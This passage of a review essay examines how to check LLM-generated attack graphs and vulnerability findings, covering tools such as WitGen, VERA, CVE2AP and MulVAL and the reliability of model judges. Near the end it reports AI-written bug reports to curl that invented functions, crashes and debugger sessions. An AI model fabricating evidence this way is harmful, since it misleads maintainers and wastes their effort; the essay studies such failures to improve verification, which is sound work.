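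The tester has to make assumptions about everything the copy of the system leaves out. If nobody records these assumptions, readers can mistake a successful test for proof that the step works on the real system.

### Witnesses that expose assumptions

Liu, Li and colleagues, in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, offer a partial answer to a similar problem in code analysis. A model that looks for bugs usually sees only a fragment of a program, so its conclusion depends on what it assumes about the rest. Liu and colleagues ask the model to write the missing code, which puts its assumptions in a form that a person can read and a computer can run.

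They call the original fragment, unchanged, together with any added code a completion. Write M(f) for the set of completions of fragment f that someone is willing to accept as realistic. The claim that f has a bug is then correct relative to M(f) if

there is some C ∈ M(f) such that the bug occurs in C

The claim that f is safe is much stronger than the claim that it has a bug, because it has to hold for every completion in M(f) that can run. An executable witness for a bug is one acceptable completion together with an input that triggers the bug. Liu and colleagues' tool, WitGen, uses GPT-5.4 to write the completion and the input. A compiler and an independent error detector check the result, and the model gets up to three attempts.

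One example is a false report about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The reported function copies text into a 40-character space after checking that the text is short enough. The length comes from another function, which is not in the code fragment. The copy can overflow only if that function gives the wrong length, such as 20 for a 40-character text. The real function gives the right length, so curl's developers rejected the report.

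WitGen found witnesses for 43 of 50 real CVEs. Given 12 false reports about curl, it found no witness for eight. For the other four, it produced programs that did fail, but only under assumptions that did not hold in curl. In one, several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) changed the same list of cookies, which never happens in curl.

When Liu and colleagues then let the model use any completion that would compile, however unrealistic, it produced a working demonstration for 10 of the 12 false reports. The same problem could affect any test whose environment is built by the model, including OpenAnt's, because a model with enough freedom over the environment can usually produce a working demonstration of a false claim.

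The witness helps because a maintainer can read the added code and see what the claim requires. The program can't show whether that requirement is realistic. When Liu and colleagues added the missing assumptions to the prompt by hand, such as that curl uses the cookie list from one thread, WitGen no longer found witnesses for the four remaining reports. But they already knew that the reports were false and why the developers had rejected them. Someone checking a new report would have to work that out from knowledge of the software.

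Failure to find a witness does not refute a claim either. WitGen found no witness for seven of the 50 real CVEs, and Liu and colleagues attribute this mostly to practical limits of the search.

They do not apply the method to attack graphs. For the false edge in the two-machine network, the equivalent of a witness would be a small test network in which control of the web server does lead to an account on the database. To build it, the model would have to add something, perhaps a database password stored on the web server. The network's owner could then check the real web server for that password.

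## The view that the model's reasoning should be audited step by step

WitGen's added code is useful because it lets a maintainer read a model's assumptions. Some researchers want the model's whole argument to be explicit too. They have the model write its reasoning in a fixed format, so that a program or another model can check each step without running the attack.

Proponents want each step audited because a correct verdict can rest on wrong reasons. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged vulnerable. The model identified the wrong line as the cause and called the faulty one "good practice", so a developer who followed its explanation would have left the flaw in place.

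An attack graph can also have a correct conclusion but a wrong reason for it. Suppose a graph of the two-machine network correctly shows that an intruder can get an account on the database, but the reason it lists is that the database accepts logins from the internet. The real reason is the password stored on the web server. A team that only blocks internet logins will not stop the intruder from using that password.

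### How often the reasons are wrong

Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 real CVEs. Each model judged the vulnerable and repaired versions of the code, once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of weakness, producing 4,560 answers. GPT-5 then compared the cause given in each answer with a reference diagnosis. GPT-5 had also drafted the reference diagnoses from CVE records, code changes and developers' discussions, but people had checked the ones used in the test.

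Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3 percent) rested on wrong reasoning. The share was 34.6 percent with the basic prompt and 26.1 percent when the prompt named the weakness. Two of the researchers checked 400 of GPT-5's decisions and found errors in 9 percent of those it had labeled mismatches and 1.5 percent of those it had labeled matches. Correcting for both error rates would lower the 30.3 percent only to about 29 percent.

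The models, which range from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4, were right in 52.5 percent of all answers. Half of the code samples were vulnerable, so guessing would have done almost as well, and some of the correct verdicts were probably lucky. Stronger models may give fewer lucky verdicts.

The share could be higher than 30.3 percent for real flaws, however, because the 2,394 verdicts include repaired functions that a model correctly called safe, which had no flaw to explain. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80 percent of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10 percent.

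The models mostly misread real code or drew bad inferences from it, for example by ignoring a check that refuted their conclusion. They invented variables or function calls less often. In an attack graph, most of these errors would be unsupported links, not invented steps.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether models still reason correctly about code that has been rewritten without changing what it does. They took 100 small synthetic programs, removed comments and names that gave away the answer, then renamed variables and added code that never runs. With the basic prompt, the average F1 score for reasoning fell from 53.5 to 26.8. When the prompt named the weakness, it fell from 62.0 to 47.5. They report these drops as 26.7 and 14.5 percent, but the figures are percentage points, and the first score actually fell by half. The description doesn't make clear whether the original programs still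 contained the hints, so removing them may account for some of the drop.

### Steps that cite earlier steps

DAGVUL, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, makes a model write its reasoning as a graph. The graph starts from literal facts about the code, continues through inferences and ends in a verdict that the code is vulnerable or safe. Each inference must cite the earlier steps it depends on and name the kind of analysis that connects them. If pa(v) is the set of steps that step v cites, the model may write v as step t only if

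pa(v) ⊆ {v₁, v₂, …, vₜ₋₁}

that is, if every step it cites is already there. Like Hou and colleagues' test for unsupported preconditions, this rule can accept a false inference, as long as it cites a step that exists.

The rule therefore needs to be combined with training. Lu and colleagues first trained two small models on 8,157 example graphs. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a model when its graph was complete and when DeepSeek-R1 judged that its conclusion matched the reference. The table shows reasoning F1 scores for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on 114 code samples.

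| Form of reasoning | Basic prompt | Weakness named |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no extra training | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Graph, no extra training | 60.4 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary text, reinforcement learning | 58.1 | 67.3 |
| Graph, full DAGVUL training | 71.0 | 77.5 |

Asking for a graph did not reliably help by itself, but the trained model did better with both prompts. It also became more cautious. With the basic prompt, 91.7 percent of the flaws it reported were real and correctly explained, but it found only 57.9 percent of all the flaws. About a quarter of its graphs still failed the completeness check.

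Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, scored 78.5 and 81.4 with the basic prompt and no DAGVUL training. They could read the rest of the project's code, so access to more evidence may matter at least as much as how the argument is structured.

### Checking a reasoning record against the code

A program can also compare the steps with the code itself. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* presents VERA, a system that does this. The paper begins with a manual review in which two security experts read the free-form explanations that four models gave for 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Depending on the model, 19 to 34 percent of the responses relied on claims that could not be confirmed from the code. In one response, Claude Sonnet 5 called a function safe because of an "accepted kernel convention" about how other code would call it.

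The paper also reports that 55 to 61 percent of the claims the explanations drew from outside knowledge, such as those about known CVEs, were factually wrong. Nearly all of the outside knowledge came from Sonnet 5, which cited it in 44 percent of its responses. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 percent, and the other two models never did. According to the paper's summary, about 60 percent of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The results table shows such claims in fewer than a third of all responses for three of the four models.

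A second model may not catch the first one's mistake. In one example, a program removes an entry from an index, frees the entry's memory a few lines later, and then writes the entry's name to a log. This is a use-after-free, meaning that the program uses memory it has already freed. An outdated comment suggests that the first operation removes the entry itself. A model correctly reported a use-after-free but, relying on the comment, gave the wrong line. The model judge relied on the same comment and accepted the explanation.

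VERA replaces the free-form explanation with a structured record. The model lists the relevant variables and operations, traces how each operation changes the memory's state, names any resulting weakness and gives a verdict. Memory may be unallocated, allocated or freed, and any access to freed memory is a use-after-free. In the example, the record has to identify the operation that freed the entry, and a program can detect that the code at that line does not free it.

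VERA runs eight checks on each record. Programs carry out five, a model carries out two, and the last uses both. To test the checks, the researchers planted 13 kinds of error in records written by Sonnet 5. They compared VERA with model judges that performed all eight checks themselves. The table covers the checks that rely mainly on programs, with Mistral Large 3 as the model judge. The ranges are for five types of weakness, and a false alarm means a check fired on a record with a different planted error.

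| Planted error | Found by VERA (percent) | Found by Mistral (percent) | Mistral's false alarms (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong list of variables or operations | 53–68 | 98–100 | 0–2 |
| Execution path never declared | 100 | 99–100 | 9–26 |
| Evidence from code that cannot run | 44–91 | 100 | 15–22 |
| Missing step in the trace | 59–71 | 94–100 | 0–1 |
| Wrong change of state | 100 | 100 | 0–1 |
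| Verdict contradicts the trace | 100 | 89–100 | 14–19 |

VERA's false alarm rate on these checks never exceeded 5 percent, and the programs give the same answer every time. But Mistral was clearly better than VERA at finding missing steps, although the paper presents this as one of VERA's strengths. The text gives a figure of 91.5 percent for VERA on that check, but the results table shows 59 to 71 percent. GPT-4.1, another judge, found only 10 to 44 percent of the missing steps, so a model judge's value depends heavily on which model is used.

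The same is true of VERA's check for unsupported assumptions, which a model performs. It caught 20 to 47 percent of the planted assumptions with GPT-4.1 and 90 to 100 percent with Mistral. This is the check that matters most for attack graphs, because a false link usually rests on an unsupported assumption.

The paper also reports that ordinary model judges miss 87 percent of the errors VERA detects. This figure depends on every error VERA reports being real, but nobody checked those reports by hand. The judges also read a free-form explanation, while VERA read a separate structured record, so the missed errors may not have appeared in the text the judges read.

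When the researchers applied VERA to the work of six models, it found errors about as often behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones. The verdict contradicted the record in 64 percent of the correct cases and 59 percent of the incorrect ones. The researchers take this as evidence that models are often right for the wrong reasons. A team that discarded every flagged report would therefore lose true reports about as often as false ones. The audit can show an analyst which step to check, but these results do not support using it to filter reports.

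### Defects that a program can find

The experiment in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* separates the work of programs and models more clearly. It uses 112 argument graphs, none of them security graphs, with only three to ten nodes each. The researchers planted one defect at a time, which gave 404 defective graphs, each with a missing field, a duplicated identifier, a reference to a nonexistent item or circular support. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed every graph three times.

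Gemini found 96 to 100 percent of each kind of defect in at least one of its three reviews. It did as well on circles, which can run through the whole graph, as on missing fields. The deterministic validator found every defect because the researchers had written it to detect exactly these kinds.

Gemini and the validator differed on the 112 correct graphs. Gemini flagged 11 of them, and its verdict changed between identical requests on 6.2 percent of the 112. The validator flagged none. If 10 of 100 graphs were defective, a reviewer with Gemini's error rates would flag about 10 defective graphs and 9 correct ones. The validator took about a millisecond, compared with nearly three seconds for Gemini.

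Gemini was more useful when checking meaning. The researchers had assigned each argument's type mechanically, without regard to its content. Gemini raised 218 objections to these types, which the researchers left out of the count but accept were largely correct. The validator could not have raised them, because a type can be on the permitted list and still be wrong for the argument.

The table applies this division to attack graphs, using the two-machine network.

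| A program can decide | Someone has to judge the meaning |
|---|---|
| Whether each step has a field for its preconditions | Whether the list leaves out a real precondition |
| Whether each link leads to a step in the graph | Whether the first step gives the intruder what the second needs |
| Whether the machine named in a step is on the network | Whether a passage that says "the server" means the web server or the database |
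| Whether two conditions depend only on each other | Whether two differently worded conditions describe the same state |

An attack graph can contain a cycle and still be correct. Control of the web server might give access to the database, and control of the database might give access to the web server. The graph is wrong only if neither machine can be reached from outside the cycle. A program can check this too, and a Datalog engine would not derive control of either machine without a starting point.

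### When a second model adds evidence

A team without enough experts may turn to another model for the questions about meaning. This helps more if the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a model acting as judge tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself, which inflates the scores of models weaker than the judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

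k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The majority vote was no better than the best single judge.

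Errors may overlap even more when models are confident. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 cases that a specialised scoring model had graded wrongly with high confidence. Language models repeated the wrong grade in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0 percent), compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the errors had been independent. Neither study concerns security, so the figures may not apply to attack graphs, but both show why agreement between judges, such as Pi and colleagues reported for GARAGE, is weak evidence that the judges are right.

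*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested reviews of code and documents containing 150 planted errors. A fresh session of the model that wrote the code and documents, paired with GPT-5.4, found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two fresh sessions of the original model found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the difference between the models. A smaller model from another company did no better than the original. Song excluded one run of the original model because its records may not have been genuine output, and could not verify that model's remaining records.

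The information given to the reviewer also affects the audit. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models code to audit together with notes from an analysis program, some of them false. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. In an attack graph, the nearest equivalent to a false assurance would be a false note that a firewall blocks a route. A reviewer that trusted the note would delete a real path.

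Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate request and then showing the auditor which notes had failed worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

Model judges do much better when they have something reliable to compare an answer with. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge given the evidence for the known vulnerability matched human experts on 48 of 50 findings. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to break-ins, three models applied a fixed scoring guide, and their agreement with a security expert was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A team that generates an attack graph for its own network has no reference graph, so these results don't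 show how well a judge would do there. Cui and colleagues, who use a model to score the meaning of their attack paths, face the same difficulty.

The closest evidence on individual links comes from *GRID* (2026), which builds graphs of facts from security texts. Human reviewers agreed with the model judge on 86.0 percent of 378 items. They rejected 12.4 percent of the links it had accepted and accepted 27.9 percent of those it had rejected. The reviewers could see the judge's decision before making their own, which may have raised agreement. If 12.4 percent of accepted links are wrong and the errors are independent, a path of five accepted links has about a 48 percent chance of containing at least one wrong link.

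### A verifier for each path

Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) use a model in this role on a large scale in *ACaM*. Their system looks for dangerous paths in AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which software tools to call. A path might lead from a stored password, through two tools that share data, to an outside server. Ordinary program analysis establishes most of the facts. A model fills in those that depend on the purpose of the code, but it may not override an established fact. A fixed search then lists the candidate paths.

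A verification agent reviews each candidate path in a separate request, so its verdict on one path can't influence the next. It receives the source code, the system's evidence, and criteria for the relevant class of vulnerability. It then marks the path as real or false and rates its severity.

The verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the high-severity candidate paths and 98.4 percent of the medium-severity ones in 43 real AI agents. This could mean that the candidates were already very good, or that the verifier accepts too many. Santra and colleagues acknowledge that the rates reflect only the verifier's judgment. Their main results include no comparison without the verifier and no test with planted false paths, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. It rejected few paths, and 85 percent of the rejections came from two of the 43 AI agents.

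There is also little reason to expect the verifier's errors to be independent of the rest of the system's. By default it runs on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it sees the evidence that produced the candidate. If that evidence is wrong, the verifier is in much the same position as the judge that read the outdated comment, although it can at least compare the evidence with the source code.

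Santra and colleagues reviewed all 123 critical paths by hand and found each one in the code as reported. They also carried out ten attacks on local copies with artificial data. These checks are stronger evidence than the verifier's output, which is the main support for the roughly 1,800 other paths they report.

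## Does a path accepted by a checker describe a possible attack?

A logic engine or planner can prove that an attack path follows from the rules and facts it was given. A network's owner wants to know whether an intruder could follow that path through the real machines. Researchers who rely on formal checks and those who insist on tests disagree about how far such a proof answers the owner's question, partly because "valid" can refer to four different properties.

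### Four properties of a path

The simplest property is that the text parses, so a planner can read it. The next is that a plan exists, meaning some sequence of actions leads from the initial state to the goal. A plan may also match the vulnerability, if its actions have the same preconditions and effects as exploiting the real flaw. Finally, the attack may work on the target system.

Suppose a model writes this PDDL action for flaw B, the flaw on the database in the two-machine network:

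```
(:action exploit-flaw-b
  :parameters (?m - machine)
  :precondition (and (reachable ?m) (has-flaw-b ?m))
  :effect (administrator ?m))
```

The model also writes an initial state in which the database is reachable and has flaw B. The planner reads both without an error and returns a plan with one step. But only someone who already has an account on the machine can exploit flaw B, and the action doesn't require an account, so the plan doesn't match the vulnerability. The plan also wouldn't work on this network, because the internet can reach only the web server.

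If the model replaces `(reachable ?m)` with `(local-account ?m)` and adds an account on the database to the initial state, the planner again returns a one-step plan. This time the plan describes flaw B correctly, but it still fails on the two-machine network because the intruder has no database account there.

The planner returns the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to compare the action with the CVE description and the initial state with the network.

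Outside security, too, models get syntax right far more often than meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models translating ordinary language into PDDL produce correct syntax more than 96 percent of the time, but that on the Planetarium benchmark they get the meaning right only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but the survey also notes that checking meaning requires a correct answer to compare against, and no such answer exists for a new domain. A team working from a new CVE record also lacks one.

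### How CVE2AP uses a planner's errors

Cui and colleagues measured the first three properties for attack paths. Their system, CVE2AP, gives a model the description of one CVE and prompts it for PDDL actions that lead from the exposed system to one of six kinds of harm, such as denial of service. Under the prompt's rules, the attacker starts without passwords, internal network access or knowledge of the system's internals unless the CVE's context provides them. The prompt can also include one or two expert-written paths and an output template.

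A program then builds a planning problem from the model's actions, and the planner Metric-FF checks the syntax and looks for a plan. If either step fails, the model receives the error message with a short list of rules for correcting common mistakes. It has up to three more attempts, after which CVE2AP returns the latest version even if it is still faulty.

The feedback covers only syntax and whether a plan exists. Cui and colleagues explain that current methods of judging meaning return a verdict or a score, which doesn't identify what the model should change. If the planner finds no plan because nothing supplies the database account, the model can add a real way to get the account or delete the requirement for it. Either change removes the error, and the feedback doesn't distinguish between them. The doubtful bridge step in the Deep Panda chain came from a similar attempt to repair a broken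 connection.

CVE2AP cannot establish the fourth property because it takes no information from any particular network. Each path exploits only one vulnerability, and Cui and colleagues leave chains of several vulnerabilities to future work, so the evaluation doesn't test links between vulnerabilities on different machines. Those links caused most of the problems in the two-machine network.

### What the CVE2AP scores measure

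Cui and colleagues scored the paths with S3Eval, which they also developed. Its three layers check syntax, solvability (whether a plan exists) and meaning. To check meaning, S3Eval compares embeddings and also has the model DeepSeek-R1 judge the path as an expert would. Both methods compare the path first with the CVE description and then with a reference path written by an expert.

DeepSeek-R1 also applies two scoring guides. With the short one, it makes a single true-or-false judgement. With the detailed one, it scores each criterion from 0 to 5, and any score below 3 counts as a violation and fails the path. A path that scores 5, 5, 4 and 2 therefore fails.

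GPT-5.5 had the best results of the six models tested.

| Measure | Correct (percent) |
|---|---|
| Syntax | 86.9 |
| Solvability | 78.6 |
| Meaning, by embedding similarity | 53.8 |
| Meaning, by DeepSeek-R1 | 93.1 |

The first, second and fourth figures are GPT-5.5's averages over 12 prompt configurations, although the paper's summary presents them as the best CVE2AP achieves. Each configuration used zero, one or two examples, with or without error feedback and with or without the template. With 21 CVEs, that makes 252 paths, of which 219 had correct syntax and 198 had a plan.

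The averages understate how well CVE2AP performs with error feedback, because half of the configurations had none. Depending on the model, feedback raised the syntax score by up to 49 percentage points and solvability by up to 41. Examples and templates had less consistent effects.

The two scores for meaning, 53.8 and 93.1 percent, are harder to interpret. Neither corresponds to a whole number of paths out of 252, so each probably averages several judgements per path. Cui and colleagues do not explain how they combined the judgements.

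More paths were correct in meaning than in syntax, which is also odd. DeepSeek-R1 must have approved some paths that the planner could not read. This is possible because a missing bracket doesn't always obscure what an action means, but it shows that the layers are not successive filters, so the 93.1 percent is not the share of working plans that also had the right meaning. If all the percentages referred to the same 252 paths and DeepSeek-R1 judged correctly, between 71.7 and 78.6 percent of those paths would have had both a plan and the right meaning.

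There is some reason to doubt that assumption. The embedding score is 39 points lower, and error feedback slightly lowered it while raising DeepSeek-R1's score by up to 12 points. Embeddings are a poor test of whether one condition satisfies another, so the lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. But CVE2AP's instructions to the generating model also follow S3Eval's criteria, such as complete attack stages and clearly named actors. A path can meet those criteria in form and still get a precondition wrong.

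A stricter test is possible where an expert's version exists. *SPAR* (2025), a study of PDDL for drones, runs each generated plan under the reference rules and each reference plan under the generated rules. The reference plans worked under the generated rules more often than the generated plans worked under the reference rules. One likely explanation is that the generated actions lacked preconditions, since overly permissive rules accept impossible plans as well as correct ones. For attack graphs, this would mean that it is easier to pass a check that known attacks are reachable than a check that generated paths are valid under an expert's rules. Cui and colleagues had expert paths for all 21 CVEs, so they could have run the harder check too, after matching the names of actions and conditions.

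### A reachable goal in all 54 exercises

Stevanovic and Wachter come closer to meeting the fourth property because their facts describe a particular target. They run three scanners and use parsers to turn the findings into MulVAL facts. Trivy looks for known vulnerabilities and unsafe settings, Semgrep searches source code for risky patterns, and Nmap finds open ports and the services behind them.

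The rules have an upper layer that describes general ATT&CK techniques and a lower layer that describes specific web flaws that scanners can detect. Intermediate conditions connect the layers so that, for example, a finding about a login form can support a general rule about gaining access. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o helped write the rules in advance, but MulVAL derives the paths without using a language model. Stevanovic and Wachter inspected the web rules by hand for errors of meaning, but did not validate them formally and left a set of tests for individual rules to future work.

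MulVAL reached a goal in all 54 web-security exercises, but its paths included every required vulnerability type in only 28 of them. The paths included half of the required types in two exercises and none in the other 24, so average coverage was 53.7 percent.

In those 24 exercises, MulVAL correctly concluded that an attacker could compromise the target, but it used none of the flaws in the known solution. Every exercise has a solution, so a rule base that declared every system open to attack would also have scored 100 percent. Stevanovic and Wachter themselves conclude that reaching a goal is not a sufficient measure of quality.

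The 24 exercises with zero coverage also account for much of the irrelevant material, because every path in them was unrelated to the required types. The average share of irrelevant paths was 83.9 percent across all exercises, which works out at about 71 percent for the other 30. Even when the graph contained a relevant flaw, a team would have had to read many paths that didn't use it.

Neither figure measures how many paths would work. The coverage score depends only on the type of vulnerability, so a path could count as a match even if it put the flaw on the wrong page of the website. Some of the unrelated paths may be workable attacks. Stevanovic and Wachter did not try the paths out.

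They do identify possible sources of error: a scanner may miss a flaw, a parser may misclassify a finding, the rule base may lack a suitable rule, or a rule may allow a path unrelated to the solution. The type most often missing was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser. They attribute such gaps to the rules or to the translation of scanner findings, but do not trace individual failures to either.

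### Whether correcting one rule is enough

Supporters of the formal approach can answer that these errors are easier to fix than errors in a drawn graph. An analyst who finds a false path can trace it to the rule responsible, and correcting that rule removes the error from every graph that depends on it. They can add that experts write bad rules too.

The best evidence for both points predates language models. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared predictions from MulVAL's hand-written rules with the results of real attacks. They built networks for eight fictitious organisations and used a commercial scanner to find vulnerabilities on 199 machines. Two teams of security specialists then attacked the networks for two days with publicly available tools. The table shows how many machines the teams took full control of.

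| MulVAL's prediction | Taken over | Not taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 |

The attackers succeeded on 29 percent of the machines that MulVAL had classed as safe and on 8 percent of those it had classed as open to attack.

The scanner had missed the flaws that the attackers used on all 34 of the supposedly safe machines. Adding those flaws by hand corrected only seven of the predictions. The other 27 remained wrong because MulVAL assumed that any flaw an attacker could exploit remotely would provide only an ordinary user's rights, whereas these flaws provided full control. Once Sommestad and Sandström corrected that assumption as well, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks. (Their conclusion says all but one, but the detailed results give all 40.)

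Here one correction fixed many predictions, but such a correction can also make a tool too permissive. When Sommestad and Sandström counted any level of access as a success, MulVAL again predicted all 40 attacks, but it also classed the vast majority of the other machines as open.

With the missing flaws added, MulVAL correctly predicted 13 of the 40 machines, but none of the 13 predicted attack paths fully matched what the attackers had done. The predicted paths included an extra step to gain administrator rights, or reused an administrator's account from elsewhere, when the original flaw had already given the attackers full control. A defender who blocked the extra step would not have stopped the real attack.

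Combining rules from several experts can also cause errors, because the experts may use the same term in different senses. Tayouri and colleagues found this among researchers who extended MulVAL. "User" could mean an account on a machine or a person who might hold several accounts. If a program combined such rules without reconciling the terms, a fact about an account could satisfy a condition about a person. A similar error occurred in the pipeline that gave machines from separate Sodinokibi campaigns the same name.

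Some hand-written rules are also deliberately broad. Tayouri and colleagues reproduce one in which a program inherits the vulnerabilities of any library it depends on. The rule helps find possible attacks, but it yields a false one if the program never calls the vulnerable part of the library.

Experts make errors too, so the presence of errors doesn't distinguish model-written rules from expert-written ones. The argument about correcting a rule once applies only when several graphs share the rule. Stevanovic and Wachter apply one rule base to all 54 exercises, so a correction could improve many graphs. CVE2AP writes new actions for every CVE, and Hou and colleagues' pipeline writes new rules for every threat report, so correcting a false one may repair a single graph and leave the same mistake in the next. A better prompt or shared vocabulary might prevent the mistake from recurring, but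 the model may not follow either.

### What a complete run adds

Researchers who favor reproduction would run the whole path. Some attack-graph researchers wanted to do this long before the field used language models. In *Attack Planning in the Real World*, Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013) observed that earlier work had not addressed how to execute and validate the paths in an attack graph, so they connected a PDDL planner to a penetration-testing tool.

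A planner can produce many more paths than anyone manages to run. In a poster presented at MIT, Colon (2025) describes a planner that analysed up to 200 machines and 1,880 exploits from Metasploit, a widely used penetration-testing program. It discovered 12 additional chains, one of which Metasploit could execute in full. The other 11 may still be possible, since a chain may need a manual step or an exploit that Metasploit lacks, but this evidence does not demonstrate that they work.

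One response is to build the path from steps that have already run. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model look for exploits on systems whose internal details the model can see. Monte Carlo tree search uses the results of running these exploits to decide which sequences to explore further. This approach needs no vulnerability graph prepared in advance, and a step that has never worked should not appear in the path.

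*RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that instead tests a complete chain after composing it. The system builds practice networks in which an attacker must pass through several machines. It accepts a chain only after an automated attacker completes the whole route and a separate verifier confirms a series of objectives that the attacker could not see.

If the attack fails, RangeFactory tries to diagnose the cause. If a step was carried out incorrectly, RangeFactory retries it a limited number of times. If the environment lacks a condition that the step needs, RangeFactory rejects the chain and records the incompatibility for future designs. This partly answers the objection that a test may fail only because the tester carried out the attack badly, although the diagnosis can be wrong.

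*ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) also turns a model's proposals into practice networks, and it adds a useful check on the links. When an attacker has to go through one machine to reach another, it tests whether the first machine can connect to the second and whether connections from unauthorised sources fail. The second test matters because a path can work even if one of its steps is unnecessary. For example, if the internet could reach the database directly, an attacker would not need to take over the web server first, whatever the graph showed.

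All 226 of their scenarios passed the final checks, including checks on the running networks, but this doesn't show that every attack in them works. Of the 867 steps, 457 rely on known vulnerabilities. For those steps, ScenarioForge checks that the vulnerable software is running and that the necessary ports and files are present, but leaves running the exploit to a participant or a separate program. Acosta and colleagues warn that passing one stage does not imply success at a later one, and the same applies to exploits attempted after the final checks.

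RangeFactory and ScenarioForge also build a network to suit the attack, so a successful run does not show whether a different network meets the same conditions. Stevanovic and Wachter suggest that attack graphs could be particularly useful in industrial plants, where operators often restrict active testing. The paths would be hypotheses to examine during a maintenance period.

### An experiment that would settle the question

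None of these studies tests both the paths that a formal checker accepts and those it rejects on the same systems. Sommestad and Sandström's exercise is the closest model for such an experiment, but its attackers rarely tried a reliable exploit from MulVAL's paths on the 74 machines that MulVAL had apparently misclassified as open. Their failure to take over a machine in two days therefore doesn't prove that MulVAL's path to it was impossible.

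A better experiment would use pairs of networks that differ in a single fact, such as whether a database flaw has been repaired. A model would generate attack paths for both networks, and each checker would accept or reject them. Skilled testers would then try a random sample of the accepted and rejected paths without knowing the checkers' decisions. The experimenters would know in advance that any path using the repaired flaw was impossible in the repaired network, even if that network had another way in.

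The experiment would first have to report how many of the accepted paths worked and how many of the rejected ones did. A checker that accepted everything would reject no working paths, but it would also accept every path that fails. The experiment would also have to use the scanner findings that a team would normally have, then repeat the analysis with a complete list of the network's flaws. Comparing the results would show how many errors came from the facts and how many from the rules.

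The causes of the false paths would matter as much as their number. If a few shared rules produced most of them, as one assumption accounted for 27 of the machines MulVAL missed, correcting the rules would take less work than testing every path. If most false paths had separate causes, correcting one cause would remove few other false paths, and each important path would need its own test.

Stevanovic and Wachter propose a different follow-up that would give the same penetration-testing agent raw scanner output, a derived graph or no graph, then compare its success and the number of dead ends it pursued. This would show whether the graphs help the agent, but not whether their paths are correct, since G-CTR's graphs seemed to help its agent even though they were imperfect.

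## Do stronger models make outside checking unnecessary?

XBOW holds that even perfect reasoning would not replace a test, so it would advise against waiting for better models to avoid the work of checking. But better models should help teams that are satisfied with a sourced draft and an expert review, because the expert would have fewer errors to find.

The closest large record of how models' errors in security work have changed comes from vulnerability reports, in which people tell a program's developers about a flaw. Like a step in an attack graph, a report can be wrong about whether the flaw exists, what an attacker needs to exploit it, or what the attacker gains. But each report covers a single finding and doesn't link steps together, so the record is better evidence on whether models still invent steps than on whether they link them correctly.

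### Invented flaws in curl

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, has written about such reports for years. curl is a data transfer program with billions of installations, and Liu and colleagues used its rejected bug reports to test WitGen. Until early 2026, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities.

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, analyzes one of the fabricated reports. It gave a nonexistent function as the cause of a crash that never happened. Its evidence was a made-up session in gdb, a tool for examining a running program, complete with invented processor register values. Someone who knew the code could probably refute such a report quickly, but Stenberg describes the burnout from refuting them many times a day.

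Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports on a February talk in which Stenberg complained about the flood of poor reports. Stenberg had also realised that language models sometimes find flaws other tools miss. According to a summary of The New Stack's article on the talk, one in twenty or thirty reports is real, down from about one in six.

curl closed the bounty on 1 February 2026 and stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a platform for receiving them. It went back in March, after finding that GitHub was not good enough for the purpose. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg writes that the reports were different from that day on. Almost all of them used AI, but fabrication was no longer a problem. The same post puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15 or 16 percent, about what it had been before the flood.

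The change lasted into the autumn, when Stenberg wrote in *"ignore the slop"* (2026) that fabricated reports had been "practically gone" since the spring, even though all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

Better models may not be the only cause of the improvement, because ending curl's bounty also removed a reason to submit guesses. Google still paid for reports, and in March its open-source reward team was complaining of "hallucinations about how a vulnerability can be triggered" (CSO Online, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*, 2026). But Stenberg's informal poll found the same improvement in dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, and the end of curl's bounty can't explain that.

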